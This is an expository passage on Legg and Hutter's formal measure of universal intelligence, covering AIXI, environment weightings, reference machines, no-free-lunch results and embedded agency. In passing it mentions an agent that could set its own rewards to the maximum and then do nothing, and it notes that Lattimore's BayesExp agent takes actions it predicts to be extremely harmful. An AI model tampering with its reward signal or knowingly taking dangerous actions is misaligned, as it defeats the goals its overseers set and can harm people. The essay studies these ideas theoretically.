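This makes the balance between early and late reward a property of each environment. One environment might give a reward of 1/2 for a correct guess at the first step, 1/4 at the second and so on, while another gives nothing until checkmate and then gives 1. An agent must handle both kinds of environment to score highly.

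The environments in E must also be computable, meaning that a program can calculate the probability of each possible observation and reward. Most conceivable rules have no finite description, so nobody could run a test with them. Environments can still involve chance, since a very short program can give heads a probability of one half even though no program can predict a series of coin tosses. Legg and Hutter point out that standard physics contains no law that breaks this condition. They think that even if somebody found one, a computable approximation to the universe would still be accurate in a huge range of situations.

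E is infinite, and equal weights on infinitely many environments would add up to infinity, so some environments have to count for more than others. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. They illustrate it with an intelligence-test question that asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. The rule 2*k* gives 10, but the rule 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Testers mark 10 as correct, and almost everyone agrees. If intelligent agents prefer simpler hypotheses, a measure of intelligence should reward that preference on average, and it does if simple environments carry more weight.

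The weight 2^(−K) halves with each extra bit of program because a bit has two possible values. Bits chosen at random would form a particular *n*-bit program with probability 2^(−*n*). With the kind of reference machine that Legg and Hutter use, the weights sum to at most 1, so Υ lies between 0 and 1.

The definition weights environments by how simple they are, which is different from how easy they are. An environment with complicated causes and effects could give the maximum reward whatever the agent did. No agent could fail in it, but it would get a small weight because its program is long. Legg and Hutter accept this because Occam's razor applies to an agent's hypotheses about its whole environment, including the parts that don't affect reward.

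Because K is uncomputable, nobody can calculate Υ exactly, and a different reference machine can change how agents rank.

### A specialist and a generalist

A toy version with only three environments shows how the weights work.

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 0.6 |
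| Weighted total | | | 0.25 | 0.244 |

The specialist scores slightly higher, although it earns nothing in two of the three environments. The weights add up to 13/32, and environment A accounts for 8/13 of that, or about 62%, so perfect success in A is worth slightly more than 60% success everywhere. A specialist in C would score only 0.03, so the formula gives more weight to success in simple environments, whether or not the agent is a specialist.

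Adding one environment to the range could also reverse the result. If it had K = 6, and the generalist again earned 0.6 and the specialist nothing, the generalist would lead by 0.253 to 0.25. The full sum includes infinitely many environments in which an agent that can do only one thing earns nothing, and their combined weight may be considerable.

But most of that weight still falls on short programs. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects to this because almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. A hundred bits is about twelve characters of ordinary text. On any natural reference machine, the rules of chess take far more than that to encode, as do most of the situations in which people consider each other clever.

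### How the sample agents rank

Legg and Hutter check whether their formula ranks a series of agents sensibly. Apart from agents that try to fail, the weakest is one that chooses its actions at random. It still gets some reward, because some environments give reward whatever the agent does. Deep Blue plays chess extremely well but scores low overall, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else.

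Both rank below a simple learner called "basic", which keeps a table of the rewards that have followed each action after each observation. It takes the most promising action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. It cannot learn to alternate between two actions, even when only alternating earns reward, because the table doesn't record the previous action. An agent called "2back" can learn this because its table covers the last two steps.

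Neither does well in an environment modelled on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward, climbing gives none, and sliding down gives sixteen times what resting would have given at that step. Climbing and then sliding earns more than five times as much as resting for two steps, but an agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom unless a random action sends it up. "2forward" adds up the next two expected rewards and climbs, so it ranks above 2back. Legg and Hutter do not include humans in the ranking. They suspect that the human brain is so specialised for human senses that some learning algorithms might have comparable scores.

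The order looks right, but it rests on an informal argument that each agent can exploit every regularity the agent below it can, and some others. However, a bigger table takes longer to fill, and when an environment's total reward is limited, an agent that learns slowly can miss most of it. In both the alternating game and the slide, the available reward halves at every step, so more than 99.9% of it is gone after ten steps. An agent that needs a dozen trials to learn the pattern gains almost nothing from knowing it. Whether 2back beats basic over the full sum depends on whether it gains more reward from its longer memory than it loses by learning more slowly.

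### AIXI

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter described some years before the formula. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives each one the probability 2^(−K). As observations and rewards come in, it raises the probability of the environments that predicted them and lowers the rest. Before each action, it considers every possible future under every remaining hypothesis and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

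Suppose there were only two possible environments, one with K = 2 in which the left button gives a reward and one with K = 3 in which the right button does. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/8, so AIXI treats the first as twice as likely and presses left. If no reward comes, it drops that hypothesis and presses right. The procedure is the same with infinitely many hypotheses, but no computer could carry it out because K is not computable. Even if K were computable, there would be far too many futures to consider.

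AIXI's top ranking is not evidence that the formula measures intelligence, because Legg and Hutter derived the formula from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to match AIXI. Hutter also proved a more informative result, that AIXI's performance converges to the best possible in any environment where a general agent can achieve this. These environments include a broad class of standard learning problems.

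### Goals that arrive as rewards

A goal enters the formula only as a stream of numbers from the environment. Nothing in a pond or a forest sends out such numbers. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the universe has no built-in reward for a particular agent, much less one whose total stays below 1. Reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, which in humans happens inside the body, as when a hot object causes pain. They don't let the agent set its own rewards, because an agent with full control could set them to the maximum and do nothing else, much as a person might take drugs. Legg and Hutter (2006) had already said in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that the most accurate model would include a separate goal system that reads the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly. For simplicity, they make this system part of the environment.

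This causes few problems for a machine trained by reward, but it suits evolved agents badly. *Interrogating artificial agency* describes a biological tradition in which an organism's goals are its own because they help keep it alive. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (2024) presents a formal model with a similar starting point. Instead of a reward signal, its organism has an order of preference among tasks and a "viability task" that describes what counts as fit behaviour. It also has a limited stock of policies it already knows.

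The difference matters for measurement. Suppose a creature evolved in simulation finds food by moving towards light. A tester connects a new input to it and sends rewards through that input, but the creature does no better than chance. Selection never linked any behaviour to the new input, so the low score shows only that the creature ignores the signal. It might still cope well if its food moved or the light changed colour. Food is a better reward for an animal than an arbitrary signal, but Legg and Hutter note that even with food, testers can easily confuse failing to solve a task with failing to discover what the task is.

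A good reply is that a tester can keep score without telling the agent. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) gives an example set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the state of their neighbours. The agent is a square block of cells, part of which forms a pattern called its heart. The agent scores 1 at every step while the heart is intact and 0 afterwards. Moving patterns called gliders may come in from outside and destroy the heart, so a successful agent has to avoid them. The agent receives no signal carrying the score, and the score need not appear anywhere inside it.

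Scoring an agent only by whether it survives still measures success, but it gives up some of the variety in Legg and Hutter's definition. They vary the goal along with the environment, whereas survival is the same goal in every environment. A tester can add smaller goals, such as pressing a lever to get food, but only by connecting them to goals the agent already has.

### Thinking that costs nothing

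V(π, μ) depends on which actions an agent takes, not on the time or memory it needs to choose them. Ray Kurzweil, by contrast, defines intelligence as the ability to make optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Pei Wang defines it as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources.

Legg and Hutter call such additions "either superfluous, or wrong". If limited resources are an unavoidable fact about the world, the definition doesn't need to mention them. If they are not, someone might discover a vastly more powerful kind of computing, and it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. A rat with human abilities would also not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. For the same reason, they argue that a machine that succeeded almost everywhere by using a gigantic table, like the one Block describes,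 would still have an amazing ability to solve problems. They treat efficiency, the amount of intelligence per unit of computation, as a separate quantity and consider it a key goal of AI research. They also point out that Υ already rewards one kind of efficiency, since an agent that learns from few observations starts earning reward sooner.

The rat is a good argument against dividing ability by brain size. But resource limits can enter a definition in another way, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell showed in 1995 with bounded optimality. Russell starts from a particular computer, M, and considers only the policies that programs on M can produce. In Orseau and Ring's account, the program runs for a fixed slice of real time at each step, such as a hundredth of a second. If it has not reached a decision by then, the computer sends a default action and the program goes on thinking during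 the next slice. The best program is the one with the highest average success:

```
π* = argmax Σ p(q) · V(π, q)      over the policies π that M can produce
```

The sum has the same form as Υ and runs over environments *q*, each with a probability p(*q*). But the environment no longer pauses while the agent computes, which rules out AIXI. Orseau and Ring observe that a real agent built to AIXI's design "would compute forever, never taking any action at all". They combine the two approaches by keeping weights for all computable environments, while limiting the agent to a fixed number of computing steps per action and a fixed amount of memory for its program and data. The agent may also rewrite its program as it runs. No general procedure can find the best such agent, but that agent is an ordinary program that a computer could run.

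Whether resource limits are superfluous depends on what counts as the agent. A program has no speed until a machine runs it. If the agent is the machine and program together, slow thinking shows up in its policy as a series of default actions while it is still computing, and it loses reward in any environment where each step takes a fixed amount of time. Legg and Hutter's formula already accounts for this loss, so they are right that a measure of what agents achieve doesn't need a separate term for resources. But Υ doesn't measure what a given machine could achieve with a better program, which engineers usually need to know and which bounded optimality addresses.

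### An agent outside its world

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player sees the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can act directly on the player's brain. They call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's view that mind and body are separate substances.

The formula for universal intelligence cannot represent a blow to the head, or an engineer editing the agent's program, because these replace the agent's policy. It can represent other bodily injuries, because the body belongs to the environment. For example, an environment can represent a fatal fall by ignoring the agent's actions from then on and giving no reward. Orseau and Ring warn that an agent may behave very riskily if it does not recognise that something outside it could alter its memory.

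They remove the separation in two stages. In the first, they place the agent's program and memory inside the environment, which can read and overwrite them, while a separate device still does the agent's computing. This change alone means that no agent can do as well as every other agent in every environment, even in the long run. For any agent, there is an environment that detects its program and gives it no reward, while giving all other agents a reward of 1 at every step.

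In the full version, which they call space-time embedded intelligence, the environment does the agent's computing as well. The agent then has exactly as much computing power as its world provides, and its designers choose only its initial program, up to some maximum length. The value of a history is:

```
V(π_<t) = Σ ρ(π_t | π_<t) · [ γ_t · u(π_1:t) + V(π_1:t) ]      summed over π_t
```

Here π_t is the agent's state at time *t*, and ρ is the probability that the world will turn the agent's past states into that one. The function u gives the score, and γ_t is the weight of time *t*. The formula has no separate terms for actions and observations, because it treats them as events in the world like any others.

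Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. Their doubt has some merit, because Orseau and Ring themselves say that the boundary between agent and environment may blur as soon as the two interact, and without a boundary it is hard to say whose success the formula measures. The problem of the cockroach's shell also returns, since the agent is no longer separate from its body. In the Game of Life example, a block of cells that happened to form a good wall around the heart might score as well as one that detected and dodged gliders.

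Other researchers have tried to repair AIXI while keeping more of its structure. One fault is that AIXI cannot represent a world that contains another AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI considers only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and AIXI's own behaviour cannot be approximated this way. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed reflective AIXI, which adds hypothetical machines that can consult an oracle about machines like themselves. This makes the agent and its possible environments equally hard to compute, and an algorithm can approximate the agent. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, but they note that reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power.

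They also study a more direct fix, in which the agent treats its actions and observations as a single sequence and tries to predict all of it. They prove that this can fail even in a world where every observation just copies the last action, because for some sequences of actions the agent's predictions never settle on the right answer. Rescaling the agent's probabilities to add up to 1 lets it learn to predict every deterministic environment. Nobody knows whether an agent without this rescaling would ever choose those action sequences by itself.

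Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, rejects the idea of intelligent software. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, makes the objection as follows. Let f₁ be a program, f₂ the hardware that runs it and f₃ the environment that determines success. The outcome is f₃(f₂(f₁)), and changing the hardware can turn success into failure, so Bennett concludes that claims about f₁ alone are pointless. This is a fair criticism of anyone who calls a program intelligent without saying what runs it. It has less force against Υ, which scores policies, because a policy is what the hardware and program do together, or f₂(f₁). Bennett's related complaint about the choice of reference machine does apply to Υ.

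Bennett describes a world of states instead of an agent facing a world, and treats a body as a limited vocabulary of statements that those states can make true. A task consists of inputs and correct outputs, and a policy is a statement that restricts which outputs are possible. While AIXI favours the simplest hypothesis that fits its experience, Bennett's ideal learner favours the "weakest" policy that fits, the one compatible with the most other statements, on the principle that an explanation should be no more specific than necessary. Bennett reports that choosing by weakness improved the rate of correct generalisation by 110–500% compared with choosing by simplicity in experiments with binary arithmetic.

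Bennett uses this to derive an upper limit on intelligence, which is reached by the weakest correct policy in a body whose vocabulary allows the weakest policies. Real bodies have finite vocabularies and cannot reach the limit, so Bennett expects artificial general intelligence to be safer and more limited than theorists have supposed. The proof assumes that all tasks are equally likely, since anything else would imply that the environment favors some goals over others. But this, like the preference for simplicity, is an assumption about which environments matter. Experiments in binary arithmetic give little evidence about which assumption better fits the real world.

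Bennett also offers a comparison that needs no weights. One system is more adaptable than another if it completes every task the other completes, and more. Few people would dispute such a ranking, but it leaves most pairs of agents unranked, such as a crow and an octopus, because each can do things the other cannot.

### Later statements by Hutter and Legg

Hutter has kept the definition while conceding problems with AIXI. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) calls the measure formal and objective, and *Unifying Foundations of Intelligent Agents* (Hutter, 2016) repeats the one-sentence definition unchanged. In a talk transcribed as *Principled discussion of ASI safety by Marcus Hutter*, he describes AIXI as possibly still the only model of superintelligence that anyone can study rigorously. But in a 2015 paper with Jan Leike, which Bennett quotes, he wrote that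 AIXI's dependence on the reference machine "undermines all existing optimality properties for AIXI". In his work with Wyeth, he also concedes that AIXI's separation from its world is a real limitation.

Legg's later remarks are about human-level AI and use people as the standard. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that no single achievement would be enough for a machine to reach human level. He would want to see it do a great many different things, with no gaps in its abilities. He returned to the subject in a 2025 Google DeepMind podcast interview, *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, his scale begins with minimal AGI, an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional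 work such as new scientific theories, and superintelligence exceeds full AGI.

These remarks set a different kind of standard from the formula, though they don't withdraw it. The formula is a weighted sum, so success in one environment can make up for failure in another. The specialist in the toy example won this way despite scoring nothing in two of its three environments, and it would have failed under a standard that allows no gaps.

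## Which environments count, and how much

In the toy example, the specialist beat the generalist only because environment A had most of the weight. Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition does not specify how much each environment should count, so the phrase "a wide range of environments" does not settle which of two agents is better. Counting every environment equally, which might seem fairest, makes all agents equally intelligent.

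### Counting every environment equally

Search algorithms look for good values of an unknown function by trying one point after another. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that whatever such an algorithm gains on one class of functions, it loses on the others. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many points and possible values, and that every function from points to values counts equally. It also assumes that success depends only on the values the algorithm finds, and that revisiting a point adds nothing to the score.

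Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that under certain conditions all agents score the same on Legg and Hutter's measure. His environments are finite-state machines, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the next state, the observation and the reward. He gives equal weight to all machines with the same number of states, allows no more time steps than there are states, and includes only machines that never return to an earlier state. Every agent's score then equals the average of the possible rewards.

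A two-step game shows why. An agent presses a left or right button and receives a reward of 0 or 1, then presses again and receives another. The second reward may depend on both presses, so an environment is a table with six entries, two for the possible first presses and four for the possible pairs of presses. Since each entry is 0 or 1, there are 2⁶ = 64 environments.

Suppose an agent presses left first, presses left again if it was rewarded, and otherwise switches to right. The first press is rewarded in 32 of the 64 environments, and in 16 of those 32 the second press is rewarded too. In the other 32, switching to right is rewarded in 16. The agent collects 32 + 16 + 16 = 64 rewards in 64 environments, an average of 1. An agent that does the opposite, switching after a reward and staying after none, also averages 1. Experience does not help, because each press uncovers an entry the agent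 has not seen, and half of the tables that fit everything so far have a 1 there.

| Agent | Average over all 64 environments | Average over the 4 where each button always pays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Stays after a reward, switches after none | 1 | 1.25 |
| Switches after a reward, stays after none | 1 | 0.75 |
| Always presses left | 1 | 1 |

The last column shows that one simple assumption is enough to break the tie. If each button gives the same reward both times, only four of the 64 tables remain, and the sensible learner does best over those four.

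Hibbard argues that the ban on repeated states is less artificial than it looks, because the second law of thermodynamics prevents the physical universe from returning exactly to an earlier state. People can still make predictions because they recognise situations that resemble earlier ones. Weighting all environments equally makes resemblance useless for prediction, because for every environment in which similar situations turn out alike, there are others in which they do not.

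### The reply that the world is not like that

The usual reply is that real problems are nothing like randomly filled tables. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition for a tie when the functions in a finite set are equally likely: the set must be closed under permutation. This means that for each function in the set, every function made by shuffling its values among the points is also in the set. A set of maps that included one smooth hill would also have to include every rearrangement of its heights. Such sets are a negligible fraction of possible sets, and Igel and Toussaint think practical classes of problems are unlikely to be among them. For functions on the real numbers, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that the tie disappears except in a few extreme cases.

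Experiments on real data also suggest that seemingly unrelated problems share enough structure for one learner to handle many of them. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) studied programs that learn to label examples. Random labels, like most long strings, almost never have a shorter description, and no learner can do better than guessing at them. But they found that trained neural networks could compress the labels of most of the real datasets they tried, even after counting the size of the network. They also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on adverts, into images. Networks designed for photographs still learned from them, although the tables have no spatial structure. These experiments involved labelling, however, and an agent that has to act must also choose what to find out.

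Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, never claimed that the world treats all functions equally. But he denies that an uneven world justifies any particular algorithm. In simplified form, his argument rests on this formula:

```
expected success = Σ P(f) · D(f, algorithm)      summed over all functions f
```

P(f) is the probability that the world presents the function f, and D is how well the algorithm does on f. P(f) depends only on the world and D only on how the algorithm works, so an algorithm succeeds to the extent that the two match. Wolpert also compares algorithms over all possible choices of P(f) and finds that they tie again. An uneven P(f) therefore helps an algorithm only if it is uneven in that algorithm's favour. In Wolpert's view, the work by Tor Lattimore and Hutter that set Occam's razor against the theorem is consistent with it, because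 they assume a P(f) that favours short programs.

Scientists make an assumption of this kind whenever they choose between methods by cross-validation, which means testing them on held-back data. Wolpert imagines a scientist who instead picks the method that did worst on those data. This scientist does as well as a normal one on average over all possible functions. Nobody would work this way, but nobody has formally stated the assumption about the world that makes it a bad idea.

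Wolpert is right that no weighting follows from logic alone, but for anyone willing to learn from past data at all, the compressibility of real datasets is a good reason to favour simple patterns. Intelligence is still meaningful under the theorem, but an intelligence score always describes success relative to some weighting, so whoever reports the score has to say which weighting it uses and why. Legg and Hutter's weighting favours simple environments, but what counts as simple depends on the reference machine.

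### Changing the reference machine

Suppose a second reference machine reverses the complexities in the toy example.

| Environment | K on the first machine | Weight | K on the second machine | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1/4 | 5 | 1/32 |
| B | 3 | 1/8 | 3 | 1/8 |
| C | 5 | 1/32 | 2 | 1/4 |
| Specialist's score | | 0.25 | | 0.03 |
| Generalist's score | | 0.244 | | 0.244 |

The specialist succeeds only in A, so its score falls from 0.25 to about 0.03. The generalist earns 0.6 in every environment, so shifting weight among them doesn't change its score. The generalist now scores almost eight times as high as the specialist, although neither agent has changed.

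Changing the machine adds at most a translator's length to K, but this bound doesn't help much here because adding *c* bits to K divides an environment's weight by 2^*c*. Three bits were enough to ruin the specialist's score, and a translator of 100 bits allows a weight to change by a factor of about 10³⁰.

Hibbard shows that the choice of machine can give nearly all the weight to any single environment, such as chess against one particular opponent. The machine produces that environment from the one-digit program "1" and runs ordinary programs only if they start with *n* + 1 zeros. The chosen environment has a weight of 1/2, and all the others together weigh less than 2^(−*n*), which is under a thousandth if *n* is 10. If the measure used this machine, Deep Blue could score close to the maximum. Legg and Hutter had warned that the choice of machine could affect how agents compare, but Hibbard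 concludes that the measure needs an explicit restriction on the machine.

### The dogmatic weighting

The most damaging results come from Hutter himself, working with Jan Leike. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct a weighting that frightens AIXI into following any policy they like. The construction has four steps:

1. Start with an ordinary weighting of all computable environments. Call the resulting mixture ξ. Facing ξ is like facing an environment drawn at random according to the weights.
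2. Choose any computable policy π, such as doing nothing.
3. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ for as long as the agent does what π would do. Once the agent departs from π, ν pays nothing forever.
4. Form a new mixture, ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ, where ε is a small number such as 0.01.

Every computable environment still has some weight in ξ′, so it meets the formal requirements just as ξ does. Leike and Hutter call it the dogmatic prior because the agent sticks to an arbitrary doctrine for fear of going to "hell", their name for a state of permanent zero reward.

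With ε at 0.01, AIXI assigns a probability of about 99% to ν and about 1% to the original mixture. While AIXI follows π, the two predict the same observations and rewards, so nothing it observes can lower the probability of ν. If it departs from π, it expects zero reward under ν and at most 1 under the original mixture, which gives an expected reward of less than 0.01 overall. So if π is to do nothing, and doing nothing has an expected reward of 0.3, or even 0.02, AIXI does nothing. A small enough ε keeps AIXI following π for any chosen number of steps, and discounting makes the rewards after that negligible.

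This lets any computable policy score near the maximum. If the measure uses ξ′, the AIXI that also uses ξ′ gets the top score by definition. That AIXI copies π for all the steps that matter, so π scores almost as much. An agent that always does nothing can thus be almost maximally intelligent under this measure. The maximum may be modest, because the weighting severely penalizes agents that deviate from π but doesn't make π more successful.

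The same construction can give AIXI a score near the minimum. Here the measure keeps the ordinary weighting ξ, and π is a policy that scores almost as low as possible on it. Such a policy is computable because a table can store the first moves of an agent that tries to minimise its reward. An AIXI with the dogmatic weighting copies π, so its score is also close to the minimum.

The measure is even easier to rig against an AIXI that uses the ordinary weighting. One only has to put nearly all the weight on an environment where the reward is always 0 if the agent's first action is the same as this AIXI's, and always 1 otherwise. This AIXI then scores close to 0, and every agent with a different first action scores close to 1.

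A poor choice of machine does much less harm to a program that only predicts than to an agent. The program makes only a limited number of extra errors, because it receives the right answer each time, whatever it predicted. An agent receives only the results of its own actions. AIXI learns to predict correctly what happens when it follows π, but it never learns that departing from π would have been safe. Leike and Hutter note that extra exploration can help. Lattimore designed BayesExp, an agent whose average performance approaches the best possible on any machine. To achieve this, it has to take actions even when its own predictions show that they are likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard by entering a trap, because even the best policy earns little there.

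A ranking of agents needs either weights on the environments or a smaller set than all computable environments. An unweighted ranking could call one agent superior only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Bennett's ranking of systems by the tasks they complete rests on a similar idea. But Leike and Hutter prove that over all computable environments no agent is superior to any other in this sense. Wherever two policies choose different actions, some environment gives a reward of 1 forever after one choice and 0 forever after the other.

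Leike and Hutter also found a universal weighting under which all agents tie, which Hibbard had wanted to construct. It applies to agents with a fixed lifetime of *m* steps. The weighting is based on a machine whose programs each begin with *m* arbitrary bits, one for each step. Each bit determines whether the environment receives the agent's action at that step or the opposite one. All combinations of bits have equal weight, so pressing left is always worth the same as pressing right. No program on this machine is shorter than *m* bits, which is a good sign that the machine is unnatural.

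### Letting environments vote

The simplest environments dominate the sum even on a natural machine, as Samuel Alexander complains in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*. One reason to object is that, as *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) points out, a very simple program can beat the cleverest human at many simple tasks. Hibbard adds that Occam's razor is a reason to prefer short answers, but the programs in Legg and Hutter's formula are questions, and longer questions are arguably harder. He also notes that no choice of machine can avoid the problem, because if infinitely many environments share a finite total weight, a finite number of them must account for almost all of it.

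Alexander therefore drops the weights and compares two agents by an imaginary election, in which each environment votes for the agent that earned more reward there. But a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow implies that with finitely many voters, any voting rule that satisfies two mild conditions makes one voter a dictator, so a single environment would settle every comparison. An agent could then match any rival by repeating the rival's recorded actions and ignoring its own observations.

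With infinitely many voters, a voting rule called an ultrafilter avoids this problem. An ultrafilter is a collection of the sets of environments that are large enough to win. Any set that contains a winning set also wins, the overlap of two winning sets wins, and for every way of dividing the environments in two, exactly one part wins. The ultrafilter is "free" if no single environment can win alone. Alexander proves that if A beats B and B beats C in the resulting ranking, then A beats C.

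Using a free ultrafilter to decide elections between agents removes the influence of simple environments completely. Only finitely many environments have a complexity of 100 bits or less, and no finite set can decide such an election. This probably goes too far, since an agent could fail in every environment that anyone will ever build and still win.

The method has other odd consequences. Alexander considers a team that acts as agent A if its first observation is an even number and as agent B if it is odd. The team always ties exactly with one of its members, because either the "even" environments form a winning set or the "odd" ones do, and the other group then doesn't affect the result. The size of a victory doesn't matter either, so earning 10,000 more counts the same as earning 0.00001 more. Alexander defends this by noting that multiplying an environment's rewards by a constant gives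 an equally good environment.

Mathematicians have also proved that free ultrafilters exist but that nobody can exhibit one, so nobody could carry out the comparison. Different ultrafilters can rank the same agents differently, as different reference machines can. Alexander regards this as an advantage, because different ultrafilters may correspond to different kinds of intelligence. But it doesn't answer the original question of which environments should count.

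### Looking for better weights

Most other proposals keep the weights and look for better grounds for choosing them. One approach is to define a natural reference machine. The criterion might be that natural machines can translate each other's programs with short translators, so that none could give a very short program to an environment that needs a long one on another. Leike and Hutter object that the length of a translator has to be judged from some starting machine, which then needs its own justification. Their calculations also suggest that the dogmatic machine could meet this criterion. With ε at 0.01, running ordinary programs on it takes only seven extra bits. The translator in the other direction has to describe π, but that description is also short if π is "do nothing".

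In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a starting machine. As Leike and Hutter describe it, he imagined moving at random from one machine to another, with shorter translators making a move more likely, and asked how often each machine would come up in the long run. These frequencies could have measured how natural each machine is, but they never settle.

Hibbard gives up on neutrality and recommends an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic. Observations and actions are numbers, so short programs tend to produce worlds in which small changes in an action have small effects, much as in physics. He also sets a minimum and a maximum program length. The minimum stops one tiny program from dominating, and the maximum makes the number of environments finite, so more complex environments no longer need smaller weights. The language and the limits are somewhat arbitrary, but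 anyone can inspect them, and tests with one very simple reference machine have given sensible scores. A reference machine that needs a special rule to give an inactive agent a high score is easy to reject, even without a formal definition of naturalness.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think these environments are missing other agents. On most reference machines, a randomly drawn environment has almost no chance of containing any, so they compare the usual weighting to designing an intelligence test for Mars. They cite a study in which chimpanzees and human children did about equally well at reasoning about space, quantities and causes, but the children did better at social tasks.

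Their alternative is the Darwin-Wallace distribution, named after the two discoverers of natural selection. It starts by drawing an environment and a population of agents at random, with simpler ones more likely. All the agents have the same possible actions and observations, so none can succeed just by having a better body. At each step an agent dies with this probability:

```
d(R) = δ(1 − R)/2 + ε
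```

Here R is the agent's average reward so far, between −1 and 1, and δ and ε are constants. If δ is 0.5 and ε is 0.01, an agent with an average reward of 1 has a 1% chance of dying at each step, and one with an average of −1 has a 51% chance. A newly drawn agent replaces each one that dies. Occasionally a new environment replaces the old one while the agents stay, which favours agents that can adapt over those that suit a single environment. After many steps, successful agents are more common than at the start, and the distribution gives more weight to environments that contain them.

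This is closer to the conditions in which animal intelligence evolved, though it leaves out reproduction, inheritance and mutation. It also rewards adapting to conditions the agent has not met. However, the distribution is uncomputable and still depends on reference machines for both the agents and the environments. Someone also has to choose the population size, the number of steps and the rates of death and replacement. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that some single reference machine might produce roughly the same weights, so their proposal is partly another way of choosing a machine. The proposal may also undervalue solitary animals, which can be good at solving problems without being good at dealing with rivals.

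For practical use, they suggest building the population of agents through testing. Agents that do well at one level become part of the environments for the next, so the tests get harder as the agents improve. Unlike a test based on human life, these tests could keep getting harder far beyond human ability.

Discussions of artificial general intelligence most commonly base the weights given to environments on human life. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) collects several examples. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues ask for the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, OpenAI's charter refers to most economically valuable work, and the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed the tasks that people are paid to do. These criteria give testers a definite standard, but they exclude anything that people cannot do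 or do not pay for, and the list of paid jobs changes from one decade to the next.

Goldfeder and colleagues would include useful tasks beyond human ability, and would measure how fast a system learns them. They use the term "superhuman adaptable intelligence" for a system that can learn to beat people at anything people do, and can also learn useful things people cannot do. They leave "useful" undefined and say that the exact definition hardly affects their argument. But the definition matters a great deal for a measure, because it determines how much weight each task gets. A system that learns chemistry quickly and carpentry slowly could rank above or below one with the opposite strengths, depending on what counts as useful.

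### Whether any intelligence is general

Goldfeder and colleagues wrote partly in response to a public dispute. In December 2025 their co-author Yann LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its generality is an illusion. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they cannot remember enough possible lines of play.

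Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". The Decoder quotes him as accepting that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. He argued that brains are still general because, like an idealised computer, they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He was also impressed that people invented chess, and everything from science to the Boeing 747, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

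Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. Even if the brain is roughly equivalent to an idealised computer, which they doubt, its limited time, memory and attention let it handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. People do not notice the problems they cannot handle because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards.

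They also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that no system can be good at every computable task, since one that spread a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. They expect a system that does both protein folding and laundry folding to do worse at each than a specialist would, unless it contains specialised parts.

The theorem supports the argument less than it seems to, because it makes all agents tie, including specialists, and only if every problem counts equally. Tasks also don't have to compete for energy, since learning one may help with another. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that this happens when tasks share structure, but add that training on several tasks can also make a system worse at some of them. They also object that Legg and Hutter's standard is unachievable, but it is meant to rank agents, and it can do that even if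 none of them can reach the top of the scale.

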